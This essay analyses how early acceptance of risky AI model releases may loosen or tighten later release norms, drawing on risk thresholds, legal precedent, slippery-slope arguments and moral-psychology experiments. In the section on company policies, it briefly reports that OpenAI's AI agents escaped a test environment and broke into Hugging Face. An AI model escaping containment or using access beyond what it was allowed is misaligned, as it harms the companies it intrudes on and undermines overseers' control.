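# How early acceptance of risky AI deployments shifts norms for later releases

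## What is a release norm, and what could change it?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) decide for each new model whether it is safe enough to release. They have no agreed test for this. They work from uncertain estimates of harm and consider what they and their rivals released before and what happened afterwards. When a developer releases a model despite a known risk and others accept it, people may hold the next model to a lower safety standard, or they may have learned that the danger was smaller than they feared.

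Two releases in November 2026 illustrate the decision. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit software security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. It rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI reported that the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. On the same day, the company gave every customer in its programme for advanced security work access to an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, which had the lower rating of "High".

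In a simplified version of the case, the earlier model spent several months with a few customers, its developer knew criminals might misuse it, and no serious attack came of it. (In the real case, OpenAI also reported a rise in attempts to misuse AI.) The riskier model is now being considered for release. The months without a serious attack may be evidence that the developer's precautions work. They may also mean only that attackers were slow, or that the developer and its customers have grown used to a danger that is as large as ever.

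### Norms, laws, policies and habits

A release norm is a shared expectation about what must be true of an AI system and its safeguards before a developer may release it. Engineers, rival companies, customers or officials can hold this expectation. It is most visible when they criticize a developer for falling short of it.

A law differs from a norm because a state enforces it, whatever anyone expects. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) describes how legal duties now attach to the safety policies that developers still write themselves. California requires large developers to publish such a policy and, within thirty days of any material change, to publish the new version with a justification. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to keep such a policy and send each update to the EU's AI Office.

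A company policy binds only one company, which can amend it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the policy behind the "High" and "Critical" ratings. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A common practice is just what most developers do, and it becomes a norm once people would consider it a failing not to follow it.

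Expectations can exceed what the law or a company's own rules demand. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who saw a widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. People inside the two companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. An employee can think a model too dangerous to release even if no law or company rule forbids releasing it. Days after Mills's report, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, a step that Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* traces to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. This one company's choice would become a release norm if other developers,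 or the people who judge them, came to expect the same.

Norms matter a good deal in this field because little else governs releases. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, found no overarching standard for responsible release and no body in a position to set one. Laws and policies have multiplied since, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, still found no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before the release goes ahead.

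### What developers publish, and how they release

A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards or halt. A safeguard is any measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm, such as a filter that blocks requests for attack code or an identity check on customers. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, the developer tightens security, restricts use and monitors the model as it runs.

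In the version of OpenAI's framework that Bengio and colleagues summarise, a model rated "High" could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must put safeguards in place. A model rated "Critical" could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must stop further development until its safeguards meet a stricter standard. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time. It judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating still allowed release, but with stronger safeguards.

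The same risk rating can lead to different actions at different companies. In Meta's framework, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, "High" means the company does not release the model. At Microsoft, it means further review and mitigation. The policies are similar, but it would be a stretch to infer a single norm from them.

When a developer releases a model, it usually also publishes a system card (or model card), which gives the results of safety tests, the basics of how the developer trained the model, and the model's known limitations. The card is often the best evidence outsiders have for judging the decision to release the model, even though the developer wrote it.

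Developers also choose how widely to release. In a staged release, the developer expands access in steps, watching for misuse and studying possible harms between them. Solaiman gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months in 2019. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Outside researchers can then study the model closely, but users can also remove its safety controls, and the developer can hardly track what they do. Plans for a gradual release can also fail. In 2022, someone leaked the weights of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, twelve days after the company began offering it on its own servers.

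### When is a risk acceptable?

One inequality captures the reasoning behind a release decision. A developer accepts a release when

R − B ≤ T

R is the estimated risk, the harm that decision-makers expect from the release, given their evidence. B is the baseline, the amount of harm in the situation they compare the new system with, expressed in the same units as R. T is their tolerance, the amount of risk above the baseline that they will accept.

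Older industries often set B at zero and state T as a number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely. Some AI companies instead state their tolerance as marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. This subtracts a baseline, so the choice of baseline matters as much as the limit.

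This inequality helps separate the ways in which one release can make the next one easier, but developers should not be assumed to calculate it with real figures. Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept, and they consider current risk estimates highly unreliable. Capability thresholds serve as a stand-in because capabilities are easier to measure, but they are imperfect because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society has prepared. The inequality also leaves out some grounds for accepting risk, such as the consent of the people exposed to it.

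The numbers below are invented and represent serious cyberattacks per year. R is the number of attacks that decision-makers expect from people using the model, and B is the number that the same people would carry out anyway with other tools.

| Decision (all numbers invented) | R | B | R − B | T | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Release |
| Second model, if the first had never come out | 9 | 2 | 7 | 4 | Hold back |
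| Second model, lower R | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | Release |
| Second model, higher B | 9 | 5 | 4 | 4 | Release |
| Second model, higher T | 9 | 2 | 7 | 7 | Release |
| Second model, small change in all three | 8 | 3 | 5 | 5 | Release |

Judged on its own, the second model fails by a wide margin. The first release can make it acceptable by changing R, B or T. It can lower R if, for example, months of use show that the safeguards stop a third of the attacks that testers had feared. It can raise B, because attackers who already have the first model could manage five attacks a year without the second. It can also raise T, if decision-makers become willing to accept more danger without having learned anything new about it. With a higher B or T, they still expect nine attacks a year, which would have stopped the release before.

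The last row is perhaps the most realistic. Each quantity changes by a single attack, and none of these changes would be enough by itself. It would be hard to find a moment when the developer lowered its standard.

### Learning and drift

Learning occurs when new evidence about risk or safeguards justifies a change in a norm. It can loosen or tighten the norm. Drift is a loosening that no such evidence justifies.

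A lower R and a higher T correspond only roughly to learning and drift. R can fall for bad reasons, as when people take a short run of luck for proof of safety. People can also raise T for good reasons that are unrelated to safety. Koessler and colleagues point out that setting an acceptable level of risk means weighing harms against benefits, and people might accept more danger from a model that could lead to new medicines. This is still drift by the definition above, because the evidence about safety has not changed, but drift in this sense is not necessarily wrong.

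A higher baseline is the awkward case because the developer raised it with its own earlier release. If criminals really do have the first model, the second does add less risk than it otherwise would.

Someone who sees only the decisions cannot separate these possibilities, because all four accepted versions of the second model in the table look like the release of a riskier model. To tell learning from drift, an observer would need the risk estimate, the baseline and the tolerance from before each release, along with the evidence that changed them. Zhu reports a similar point from an assessment of safety frameworks by Stelling and colleagues, which is that an outsider cannot distinguish adaptation from weakening without a log of changes.

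Writing down the tolerance (T) in advance helps, but only partly. Koessler and colleagues note that companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that an estimated risk is acceptable. A limit fixed beforehand prevents this, but it also gives companies more reason to produce a low risk estimate (R) in the first place.

### Ratchets

A ratchet is a process that moves a standard in one direction and resists reversal. A norm that loosens after good news and tightens again after bad news is not ratcheting, because it doesn't resist reversal.

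Open-weight releases show how a downward ratchet could work. Suppose the first model in the table had been open-weight, and later evidence convinced everyone that releasing it had been a mistake. The developer could apologise and change its policy, but it could not take back the copies people had downloaded. Anyone who kept comparing new models with what attackers already had would still use a baseline of five attacks a year rather than two.

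A better product can start an upward ratchet. Koessler and colleagues' list of tests used in other industries includes requirements to use the best available technology and to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which typically means until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under either test, a cheap new safeguard means a developer has to do more. In the invented example, if a rival design does the same work at a risk of 0.5 attacks a year and people adopt it as the baseline, the first model scores 4.5 against a tolerance of 4. It fails, although it once passed comfortably. It would then be hard to defend dropping a safeguard that works and costs little.

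### Three views of early acceptance

The most pessimistic view is that early acceptance lowers later standards. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that each generation of AI deployed without catastrophe expands the "implicit safety baseline" for the next and makes stricter standards harder to argue for. The title borrows the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how a departure from a safety standard comes to count as normal because no disaster follows. The argument rests on three well-documented disasters, the *Challenger* space shuttle, the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the Boeing 737 MAX. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that such cases can show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure. One reason is that organisations that relaxed a rule and turned out to be right are investigated less often.

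Others would reply that norms relax mostly because of experience. Staged release makes sense only if a developer can learn something between the stages and act on it. Early caution can also be excessive. Koessler and colleagues warn that a threshold may be too strict if it is based on what a model could possibly do, without considering how likely the harm is. On this view, a looser norm is often a correction. The argument is weakest on the quality of the experience. Bengio and colleagues find that a lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it difficult to tell how well current precautions work. A year that appears uneventful may therefore partly reflect a failure to record incidents.

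Standards may also rise as safer options appear, as in the upward ratchet. Developers already set stricter requirements for Critical models than for High ones, and once a safeguard proves workable, critics can ask for it in later releases. But stricter safeguards don't necessarily mean lower risk. If models grow dangerous faster than protection improves, a developer can add more protection to each new model and still accept more risk with every release.

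## Does permitting one risky release give a moral reason to permit the next?

Suppose a developer released a model that it knew criminals could misuse, and hardly anyone objected. It now wants to release another model with about the same risk. A critic who accepted the first release objects to the second, and the developer accuses her of inconsistency. The ethical question is whether she ought to accept the second release, which is separate from the psychological question of whether people tend to accept one.

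### The consistency argument

The developer argues that the second release is morally permissible because the first was, the second is like it in every morally relevant respect, and we must judge like cases alike. An earlier judgment used this way is a moral precedent.

The argument is valid, but the critic still has choices. Grant Lamond's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists the responses open to someone who faces an analogy in ordinary moral argument. She can accept that the cases are alike, point to a relevant difference, or decide on reflection that she misjudged the first case.

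The developer may have misjudged the first release, which is a serious problem for her argument. If the two releases really are alike, consistency requires the same verdict on both, but someone who is sure that the second is wrong can meet that requirement by concluding that the first was wrong too. So the developer needs a further reason to let the first judgment stand even if it was a mistake.

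It is also hard to say what a past decision is a precedent for. Lamond recalls a case in which a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The court held the manufacturer liable even though she had no contract with the company. That decision could be a precedent for cases about drinks, about anything people consume, or about any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. Courts usually decide how far it extends by reading the reasons in the judgment. Similarly, releasing a hacking tool to a few security firms could be a precedent for releasing only that tool's successors, or for releasing any dangerous model to vetted customers. If the developer gave no reasons, people can read the precedent as broadly as suits them.

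The second release always differs from the first in that its risk comes on top of the first's. Even if each release adds the same risk, a person could accept one or two and reasonably refuse the tenth.

### Precedent, rules and experience

A past decision can guide a new one simply as evidence. If careful people with good information approved the first release, that is some reason to think they were right, and that approving a similar release would be right too. Lamond calls this theoretical authority. The decision loses this authority once we learn that those who tested the first release made a serious error.

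Following a rule, by contrast, doesn't require knowing about any earlier release. Someone who applies the rule "release no model that fails test X" only has to check whether the model failed test X.

Precedent in the strict sense requires a decision-maker to treat an earlier decision as binding even if she disagrees with it, as the legal scholar Frederick Schauer stresses in *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* (2007). *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* gives the example of US Supreme Court Justice Stewart, who dissented in *Griswold v. Connecticut*, a case about contraception, but later followed it in the abortion case *Roe v. Wade*, largely because he accepted its force as precedent. The same article calls such cases exceptions, since the justices have generally been better at announcing the importance of precedent than at letting it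 constrain them.

Lamond observes that individuals don't normally treat their own past decisions as binding, and that they think again if they come to doubt one. Institutions more often feel bound by what they did before, and AI developers and regulators are institutions. But an institution needs a good reason to repeat a decision it now thinks wrong, and Lamond considers several.

Fairness is the most obvious reason to permit the next release. If a regulator let one company release a risky model and now refuses a rival with a similar one, the rival has a grievance. Lamond replies that the first company was lucky, and that equality doesn't require anyone to repeat a mistake. He thinks fairness has real force when the reasons were so evenly balanced that either decision would have been acceptable. The later decision-maker should then stick with the one already made. The uncertainty in estimates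 of AI risk doesn't by itself put AI releases in this group, because there may be only one right decision even when the regulator can't tell which it is.

A company that spent a year building its next model because people accepted the last one may also argue that it should be allowed to release it. Lamond finds this kind of argument circular, because only legitimate expectations count and a past decision doesn't create one by itself. A firm that orders stationery in January, for example, hasn't promised to order more in June. Institutions also often announce that a decision does not set a precedent.

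Predictability is a better reason, because people can plan if they know that decision-makers will follow earlier decisions, sometimes even mistaken ones. Lamond adds that we must weigh this benefit against the moral cost of the mistake, and that a system which binds people to mistakes needs someone with the power to overrule those mistakes. AI developers would benefit from a predictable standard, but a mistaken release could do grave harm, and no body has the accepted authority to overrule a bad release norm the way a high court can overrule a bad decision. An earlier release therefore seems to create at most a weak presumption in favor of permitting the next.

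### Horty's reason model

Even a binding precedent leaves later courts some freedom, because they can distinguish it by pointing to a difference in the facts and making a narrower ruling that would still support the original result. In Lamond's example, a trustee wrongly gives away property he holds for someone else, and a court rules that the recipient must return it. A later court may let a different recipient keep such a gift because she had already used it as security for a loan.

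The philosopher John Horty has developed a precise account of how much freedom this leaves, known as the reason model. It builds on Lamond's proposal that a precedent is a decision about the balance of reasons in one case. It works in four steps:

1. List the factors in the first case that favour each outcome.
2. Record the outcome and the reason for it. The reason consists of one or more of the factors on the winning side.
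3. Derive a priority. If W is the reason given and L is the set of all the losing factors in the case, the decision establishes that W outweighs L, or W > L. W then also outweighs any smaller selection from L, and adding further favourable factors to W does not weaken it.
4. Turn to the new case. A decision-maker may choose any outcome, for any reason, that does not contradict a priority already established. The precedent constrains her when every reason she could give for one of the outcomes would produce a contradiction.

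Take an invented model that finds flaws in software. Two factors favour release: it helps security teams repair their systems ("defence"), and only customers who pass an identity check can use it ("vetting"). Two count against: criminals could use it in attacks ("misuse"), and testers found ways around its safeguards ("bypass"). The developer releases the model and gives defence and vetting together as its reason. The decision establishes this priority:

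{defence, vetting} > {misuse, bypass}

The table shows four possible versions of the second release.

| Second release (invented) | Factors for | Factors against | Result under the precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same factors | defence, vetting | misuse, bypass | Must permit |
| Safeguards repaired | defence, vetting | misuse | Must permit |
| Open to everyone | defence | misuse, bypass | May permit or refuse |
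| Attacks without human guidance | defence, vetting | misuse, bypass, autonomy | May permit or refuse |

The first release was permitted because the model's value for defence and the vetting of its users together outweighed the risks of misuse and of bypassed safeguards. If the same factors apply to the next model, refusing to release it because of either risk, or both, would imply that the risks outweigh defence and vetting, which contradicts the first decision. If the safeguards have since been repaired, the case for release is stronger. If the next model is open to everyone, there is no vetting, so half of the original reason is missing and the precedent doesn't apply.

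In the last version, the new model can carry out an attack without a person directing each step. A critic can use this new factor, "autonomy", to distinguish the second release from the first. Nobody has yet ranked autonomy against anything, so she can refuse the second release on the grounds that autonomy outweighs defence and vetting without contradicting the precedent. She would contradict it if she refused because of misuse and bypass alone.

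She is equally free to permit the release. If she does, and again gives defence and vetting as the reason, the priority becomes

{defence, vetting} > {misuse, bypass, autonomy}

and she can no longer refuse a third model with the same factors. At each stage she could have refused, and she never broke a rule, but the precedent now covers a much more dangerous product than the one she first accepted.

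The reason a developer gives for a release also affects which later releases it must permit. Had the developer cited defence alone, the first decision would have established {defence} > {misuse, bypass}, which would have required permitting the version open to everyone. A developer that wants to avoid such commitments should therefore state the narrowest reason that supports its decision. Publicity about a new model tends to be broader, because praising what the model can do is easier than listing the conditions that made it acceptable.

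This basic version of the model treats each factor as either present or absent. An AI system that finds ten times as many flaws as its predecessor would have the same "misuse" factor, so this version is plainly inadequate for AI. Horty has extended the model to factors that come in degrees. In the first extension, surprisingly, a precedent constrained later decisions only where the new case was at least as strong for the winning side. An earlier release would then require people to permit a later one only if the later one was no worse on any count, a condition that a more capable system will seldom meet. Horty has since proposed a modification that avoids this result.

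Horty's model also assumes that the earlier decision is binding. A critic can use it to work out what standing by the first release commits her to, but it gives her no reason to stand by that release if she now thinks it was wrong.

### Slippery slopes

Unlike the consistency argument, which uses the first release to justify a second, a slippery slope argument opposes the first release because it could lead to the second. The law professor Eugene Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines a slippery slope as any situation where a decision you might find appealing materially raises the probability that other people will later make a decision you oppose. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* likewise says that the later step need only become more likely, not inevitable or even probable.

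That article cites the philosopher Walton's division of slippery slope arguments into four types: sorites, precedent, causal, and a full type that combines them. Each type needs different support. A sorites argument is named after the puzzle of a heap of sand that seems to remain a heap each time someone removes a grain. For example, someone might argue that if a model that can find 100 software flaws is acceptable, so is one that can find 101, and so on up to 10,000. The argument depends on each step being morally trivial, but many trivial steps can add up to a serious difference, and a limit can be worth having even if its exact position is arbitrary, as with speed limits. An argument from precedent needs the premises of the consistency argument and a reason to keep to the first judgment. A causal argument needs evidence about what people will do.

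Volokh is mostly concerned with causes. He quotes a familiar objection, that we should not reject a sound decision today for fear of having to draw a sound distinction tomorrow. He answers that somebody else may be drawing the distinction, so a sensible line between the two steps is enough only if other voters, judges and legislators are likely to draw it.

Permitting one step can lead to the next without anyone changing their mind. In Volokh's invented example, a city considers putting up street cameras. Some 20 per cent of voters want no cameras, 20 per cent want cameras without face recognition or permanent recordings, and 60 per cent want cameras with both. Of the voters who want cameras of either kind, 30 per cent object to the cost. The full system would get only 42 per cent of the vote, but the basic one gets 56 per cent and passes. A few years later, with the cameras already paid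 for, 60 per cent support adding the other features. The moderates who wanted only basic cameras helped bring about the outcome they disliked most. Likewise, an AI developer that has paid for the computers and customer checks behind one risky release could find the next one cheaper to make, even if its view of the danger hasn't changed.

An attitude-altering slope works by changing people's opinions. People often infer from a rule's existence that the reasons behind it are probably sound, and then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. The first step can also change what counts as extreme. Volokh's blog post *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects* describes an imaginary country with no restrictions on handguns, where a total handgun ban looks like a large step. After the country bans small, cheap handguns, the total ban looks more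 moderate because it falls between the existing law and a ban on all firearms. Similarly, once vetted firms have a model and some people are calling for open weights, release to any paying customer could look moderate. The slope works only if people notice the first release, take it as a sign that releases of that kind are acceptable, and apply that lesson to the next one, which experiments can test.

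A small-change-tolerance slope needs much less, because people only have to let each step pass. Volokh says they do so partly because they are busy and may reasonably ignore a minor change, and partly because they don't want to seem extreme or petty by fighting it. The changes can then add up to something they would have resisted if it had been proposed all at once. Vague rules probably make this easier, since nobody can say exactly which step went too far. AI policy often uses phrases this vague, such as "adequate safeguards".

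This slope requires steps that are small enough to ignore and frequent enough to add up, and opponents who are reluctant to seem insistent. The Volokh Conspiracy points out that if a law's opponents don't mind seeming insistent but its supporters do, the slope probably won't happen. AI releases often come in modest upgrades, but they also attract critics who are willing to be insistent.

The possibility of a slippery slope isn't enough reason to assume one. Volokh accepts that slopes would be unlikely among fully rational voters with unlimited time and simple preferences, because a proposal that was unpopular before the first step would still be unpopular after it. He also notes that some first steps make the later one less likely. Releasing a model might do this if it led to a minor accident. Fear of a slope may also lead people to reject a useful first step only because they don't trust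 others to stop there, which Volokh calls the slippery slope inefficiency.

A sound slippery slope argument gives people a reason to refuse the first release, so it doesn't support a developer who wants to make the second. If people permitted the first anyway, and can now see what it is leading to, they have more reason to refuse the second.

### When a permission lapses

A critic who does not want to condemn the first release can also reply that she accepted it because nothing safer could do the job. Now something safer can, so her permission no longer holds. A doctor does not contradict herself if she prescribes a drug with serious side effects because it is the only treatment, then stops when a gentler drug appears.

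The reason model can represent this reply in two ways. "Nothing safer exists" may have been part of the reason for the first release. In that case, once a safer tool appears, the full reason no longer holds, so the precedent doesn't apply and the critic can refuse the second release because of the old danger of misuse. If instead the developer gave only defence and vetting as its reason, the precedent still applies, and the critic must treat the safer tool as a new factor and argue that it outweighs defence and vetting. The critic is therefore in a stronger position if somebody said at the time that the first release depended on there being nothing safer.

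The reply is strong only if the critic really accepted the release on that condition, rather than thinking of it afterwards, and if the alternative is as effective. If a safer model finds only half as many flaws, switching to it leaves some systems unrepaired and the people who depend on them at risk. The reply is weaker still if the original reason for accepting the release was that rivals were selling something just as dangerous, since a safer product doesn't remove those rivals.

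Another reply is that nobody judged the first release permissible; they may only have excused or tolerated it. To justify an act is to judge it permissible in the circumstances. To excuse it is to hold that it was wrong but that the person who did it deserves little or no blame. To tolerate it is to put up with it while still objecting, perhaps because stopping it would have too many drawbacks or because nobody has the power to.

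Only a justification supplies the first premise of the consistency argument. If a developer releases a dangerous model because an outside laboratory falsified the safety tests, people may excuse the developer without thinking the release was acceptable. A government may consider a release reckless but tolerate it because no law forbids it. And someone who does nothing when a model's weights leak does not necessarily approve of the leak. The law also distinguishes these judgments. Lamond notes that duress is no defence to murder in English law, partly, it is said, because duress is at best an excuse. Provocation can reduce murder to manslaughter, perhaps as a concession to human frailty, but the killing is still a crime.

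Consistency also applies to excusing and tolerating releases, but neither implies that a release was right. Whoever excuses one developer for relying on false test results should excuse another in the same position. But an excuse based on ignorance is hard to use twice, because a developer that knows the testing laboratory is unreliable can't claim it was deceived. A company may also fairly ask for the same leniency that officials showed its rival. Its complaint is about unequal enforcement, so it can succeed even if both releases were wrong.

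This reply suits people who objected to the first release at the time or had no say in it. The developer can hardly claim to have merely tolerated a release it chose to make, and the claim would not be very convincing from officials who praised the model or customers who built their businesses on it.

### What outsiders see

The developer can answer that outsiders cannot see these distinctions. Rival companies, investors and the public saw a dangerous model come out and nobody stop it, without knowing that one official thought the release wrong but lacked the power to prevent it, or that another approved it only until something safer came along. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, Volokh similarly observes that a law changes people's attitudes through the justification they perceive for it, which may not be the one its supporters had in mind.

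This is a plausible account of how people come to expect later releases. But Volokh is writing about laws and court decisions, which carry an official approval that a company's release does not. People may be slower to infer that a release was right just because a company went ahead with it.

The answer fails as a moral argument for the second release. If outsiders wrongly believe that the critic approved the first release without conditions, she has a reason to correct them, but no duty to act as if they were right. Their mistake does affect how people should have handled the first release. If people could foresee that others would copy it and overlook its conditions, that was a drawback of permitting it and a reason to make the conditions hard to miss.

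The Volokh Conspiracy (2022) suggests combining a first step with assurances that people will reject the later one. Such assurances can also make the first step easier to accept. Volokh argues that a constitutional right can have this effect, because voters who trust the courts to block an extreme law have less reason to fear a mild one. In his street example, the city could also buy cameras that don't work with face recognition, which would make the later step expensive.

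A developer could do something similar by offering a risky model for one year to specified types of customers, and publishing in advance the conditions that would end access. If access then stopped when a safer model appeared, outsiders would see the condition take effect. This would not work for an open-weight release, because the developer cannot withdraw the weights once they are public.

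## Do people judge a risk more leniently after accepting a smaller one?

People may find a release easier to accept after accepting an earlier one, even if the earlier one gives nobody a moral reason to permit it. They may tolerate more risk than before (a higher T in the inequality R − B ≤ T), or they may see less risk in the same facts (a lower R). Psychologists have run many experiments on these shifts, usually with jars of pennies, cheating games or coloured dots. The results are mixed, and one of the main experiments on growing leniency has failed to replicate.

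### Stretching a category

Acceptance might spread because people sort things into categories. Suppose they already consider a hacking tool for vetted security firms fit for release. The more its successor resembles it, the more likely they are to put the successor in the same category. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, proposed that people reappraise category boundaries in this way, and that this helps explain why slippery slope arguments persuade them.

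In their first experiment, the probability of the feared outcome had a robust effect on how people rated a slippery slope argument. In the second, which had two versions, people found arguments stronger when they put similar items in the same category. In the third, which was correlational, participants' confidence in their own categorising predicted how strong they found an argument, and this link depended on how similar the two ends of the slope were.

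For AI, the theory predicts that acceptance will spread more easily through a series of modest upgrades than across one large jump in ability. It doesn't directly predict whether visible harms matter, though an accident might make the next model seem less similar to the last. The evidence is also indirect, because participants judged arguments about where a first step would lead, rather than accepting one case and then judging another. Someone who sees how similar the next model will be may even reject the first one for that reason.

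There is little research on this question. *And the next thing you know* (2025), which examines ideological differences in slippery slope thinking, identifies only a few lines of empirical work on what drives such thinking. One of them found that people's response to a slippery slope argument also depends on who makes it.

### Gradual change in other people's conduct

Regulators and outside critics mostly judge what other people do. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) tested whether people judging others let more misconduct pass when it grows slowly. In the first of four studies, 76 people, mostly students, judged guesses about how much money was in photographed jars of pennies. In the rounds that mattered, each jar held about $10.

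To approve a guess, a participant had to sign a statement that she honestly believed it was within 10 per cent of the true amount. She then earned 4 per cent of the guess. A computer checked the guesses one time in ten and fined her $5 if she had approved one that was off by more than 10 per cent. Approving a guess of $14 for a jar holding $10 earned 56 cents against an expected fine of 50 cents, so signing the false statement was slightly profitable.

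Half of the participants saw ten roughly accurate guesses, then a jump to about $14 in the eleventh round. The other half saw guesses that rose by 40 cents each round and passed the 10 per cent limit in the fourth. Both groups saw the same guesses in rounds eleven to sixteen, so any consistent difference in approval should have come from what they had seen earlier. Across the four studies, Gino and Bazerman reported that people criticised misconduct less often when it had grown gradually, and attributed part of the effect to people not noticing the change.

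Bazerman no longer stands by the paper, which would otherwise be an attractive model of how a regulator might overlook safeguards that weaken a little with each release. On Many Co-Authors, a site where Francesca Gino's collaborators report on their joint work, he states that she was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had access to the raw data. He later took part in a direct replication of a representative study, which did not confirm the original result, and wrote in February 2025 that he had lost faith in the paper's claims. FORRT's atlas of replication attempts also lists one failed replication, possibly the same one, on its *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* page.

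Journals have retracted other papers by Gino, and Amabile, Kaplan and Cole (2023), in *Final Report of Investigation Committee Concerning Allegations against Professor Francesca Gino*, reported to the dean of Harvard Business School on allegations of research misconduct. Because the penny-jar finding failed to replicate, the paper isn't good evidence that gradual change makes people lenient. The failure doesn't show that anyone falsified the data, since honest findings can also fail to replicate.

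The groups were also small, at 38 people each. With one yes-or-no decision per person, an experiment of that size could reliably detect only gaps of about thirty percentage points or more. Each person made several decisions, which helps, but probably not enough to make a small effect easy to find.

Even a successful replication would leave it unclear what had changed. Participants received no feedback until the end, so those who watched the guesses creep up may have come to believe that the jars held more money, which would be a factual error, or an error in R. Someone who knew that a guess was false and signed anyway would have shown a higher T. An AI regulator who approves a weaker set of safeguards could be making either mistake. Better measurement helps with the first, and a fixed limit helps with the second.

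### Small steps in one's own conduct

A developer deciding on its own release has more to gain from leniency than a bystander does. In *The Slippery Slope*, Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) studied people's own misconduct and found that moral disengagement can make them behave less ethically over a series of gradually increasing indiscretions. The term comes from the psychologist Albert Bandura and covers the ways people free themselves from their own moral standards, such as telling themselves that a lie hurts nobody.

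The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* reports that the same researchers prevented cheating in one experiment by having participants think about risk and possible bad outcomes just before they had the chance to cheat. If this carries over to AI, visible harms should make developers more careful by reminding them of the consequences, and a long period without them should remove that reminder. To remind staff of the risks itself, a developer could have them describe the worst plausible misuse of a model just before they vote on its release.

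*When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025), a more recent set of six experiments, supports part of this account. It reports that repeated transgressions can lead people to start cheating continuously. Gradual change and self-serving rewards made this shift easier, while drawing people's attention to their own self-interested actions made it harder.

Sudden temptation can be more dangerous than gradual temptation. PsyPost's *When 'golden opportunity' to bribe arises, it's hard to pass up* (2017) describes four studies in which people were more likely to bribe someone when the opportunity came suddenly than when it came at the end of a gradual process. One possible reason is that a person who takes a single large step has to justify it only once. Similarly, a developer might abandon a safety standard all at once when a rival's launch threatens its business, even after years of keeping to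 it.

These findings are compatible. Repeated small breaches might make a large one more likely than if the person had committed none, and a sudden temptation might make it more likely still. But the findings also mean that people can commit a serious breach without a history of small ones, and that such a history doesn't reliably predict a serious breach.

Cheating experiments are most comparable to AI deployment when a developer breaks a rule it has already accepted, because participants in most of these experiments know they are cheating. A developer that releases a model before finishing the tests its safety framework requires is in a similar position. But if it finishes the tests and sincerely judges the remaining risk acceptable, it has no violation to justify to itself, even if outsiders think it judged badly.

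### Treating what is common as right

People also judge whether an act is right partly by how common it is, a heuristic, or mental rule of thumb. In *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues (2018) ran nine experiments and found that how common a behaviour was consistently influenced how morally acceptable people thought it was. Björn Lindström suggested in a Karolinska Institutet press release (2017) that this heuristic could explain why moral attitudes change over time.

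*People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of norm that are directly relevant to AI. A descriptive norm is what people commonly do, and an injunctive norm is what people believe others ought to do. Across six studies with 2,671 participants, the researchers described various behaviours as common or uncommon. In response, participants changed both their beliefs about the injunctive norm and their own moral judgments.

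A release norm is an injunctive norm because it concerns what developers ought to do before a release. These experiments therefore suggest how a common practice could become an accepted standard. People may see it as a failing when one company releases a model whose safeguards testers can bypass, but decide that such safeguards are good enough once ten companies have done the same, even though nobody has learned anything new about the danger. If such releases became rare again, the same tendency would make people judge them more harshly.

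Some of this leniency could be reasonable. If ten companies each investigate a risk and all accept it, their agreement is some evidence that the risk is tolerable. But if nine of them copy the first, only one investigation supports all ten releases. An observer who counts releases without asking how the companies decided will mistake copying for evidence, and the norm will drift.

The link between commonness and approval also appears outside the laboratory. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* analyses a survey in which more than 35,000 people in 31 countries rated how common and how justified eight questionable behaviours were, such as cheating on taxes. People who thought a behaviour was common tended to find it more justified than people who thought it was rare. Each person also tended to find the behaviours they considered common more justified than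 those they considered rare.

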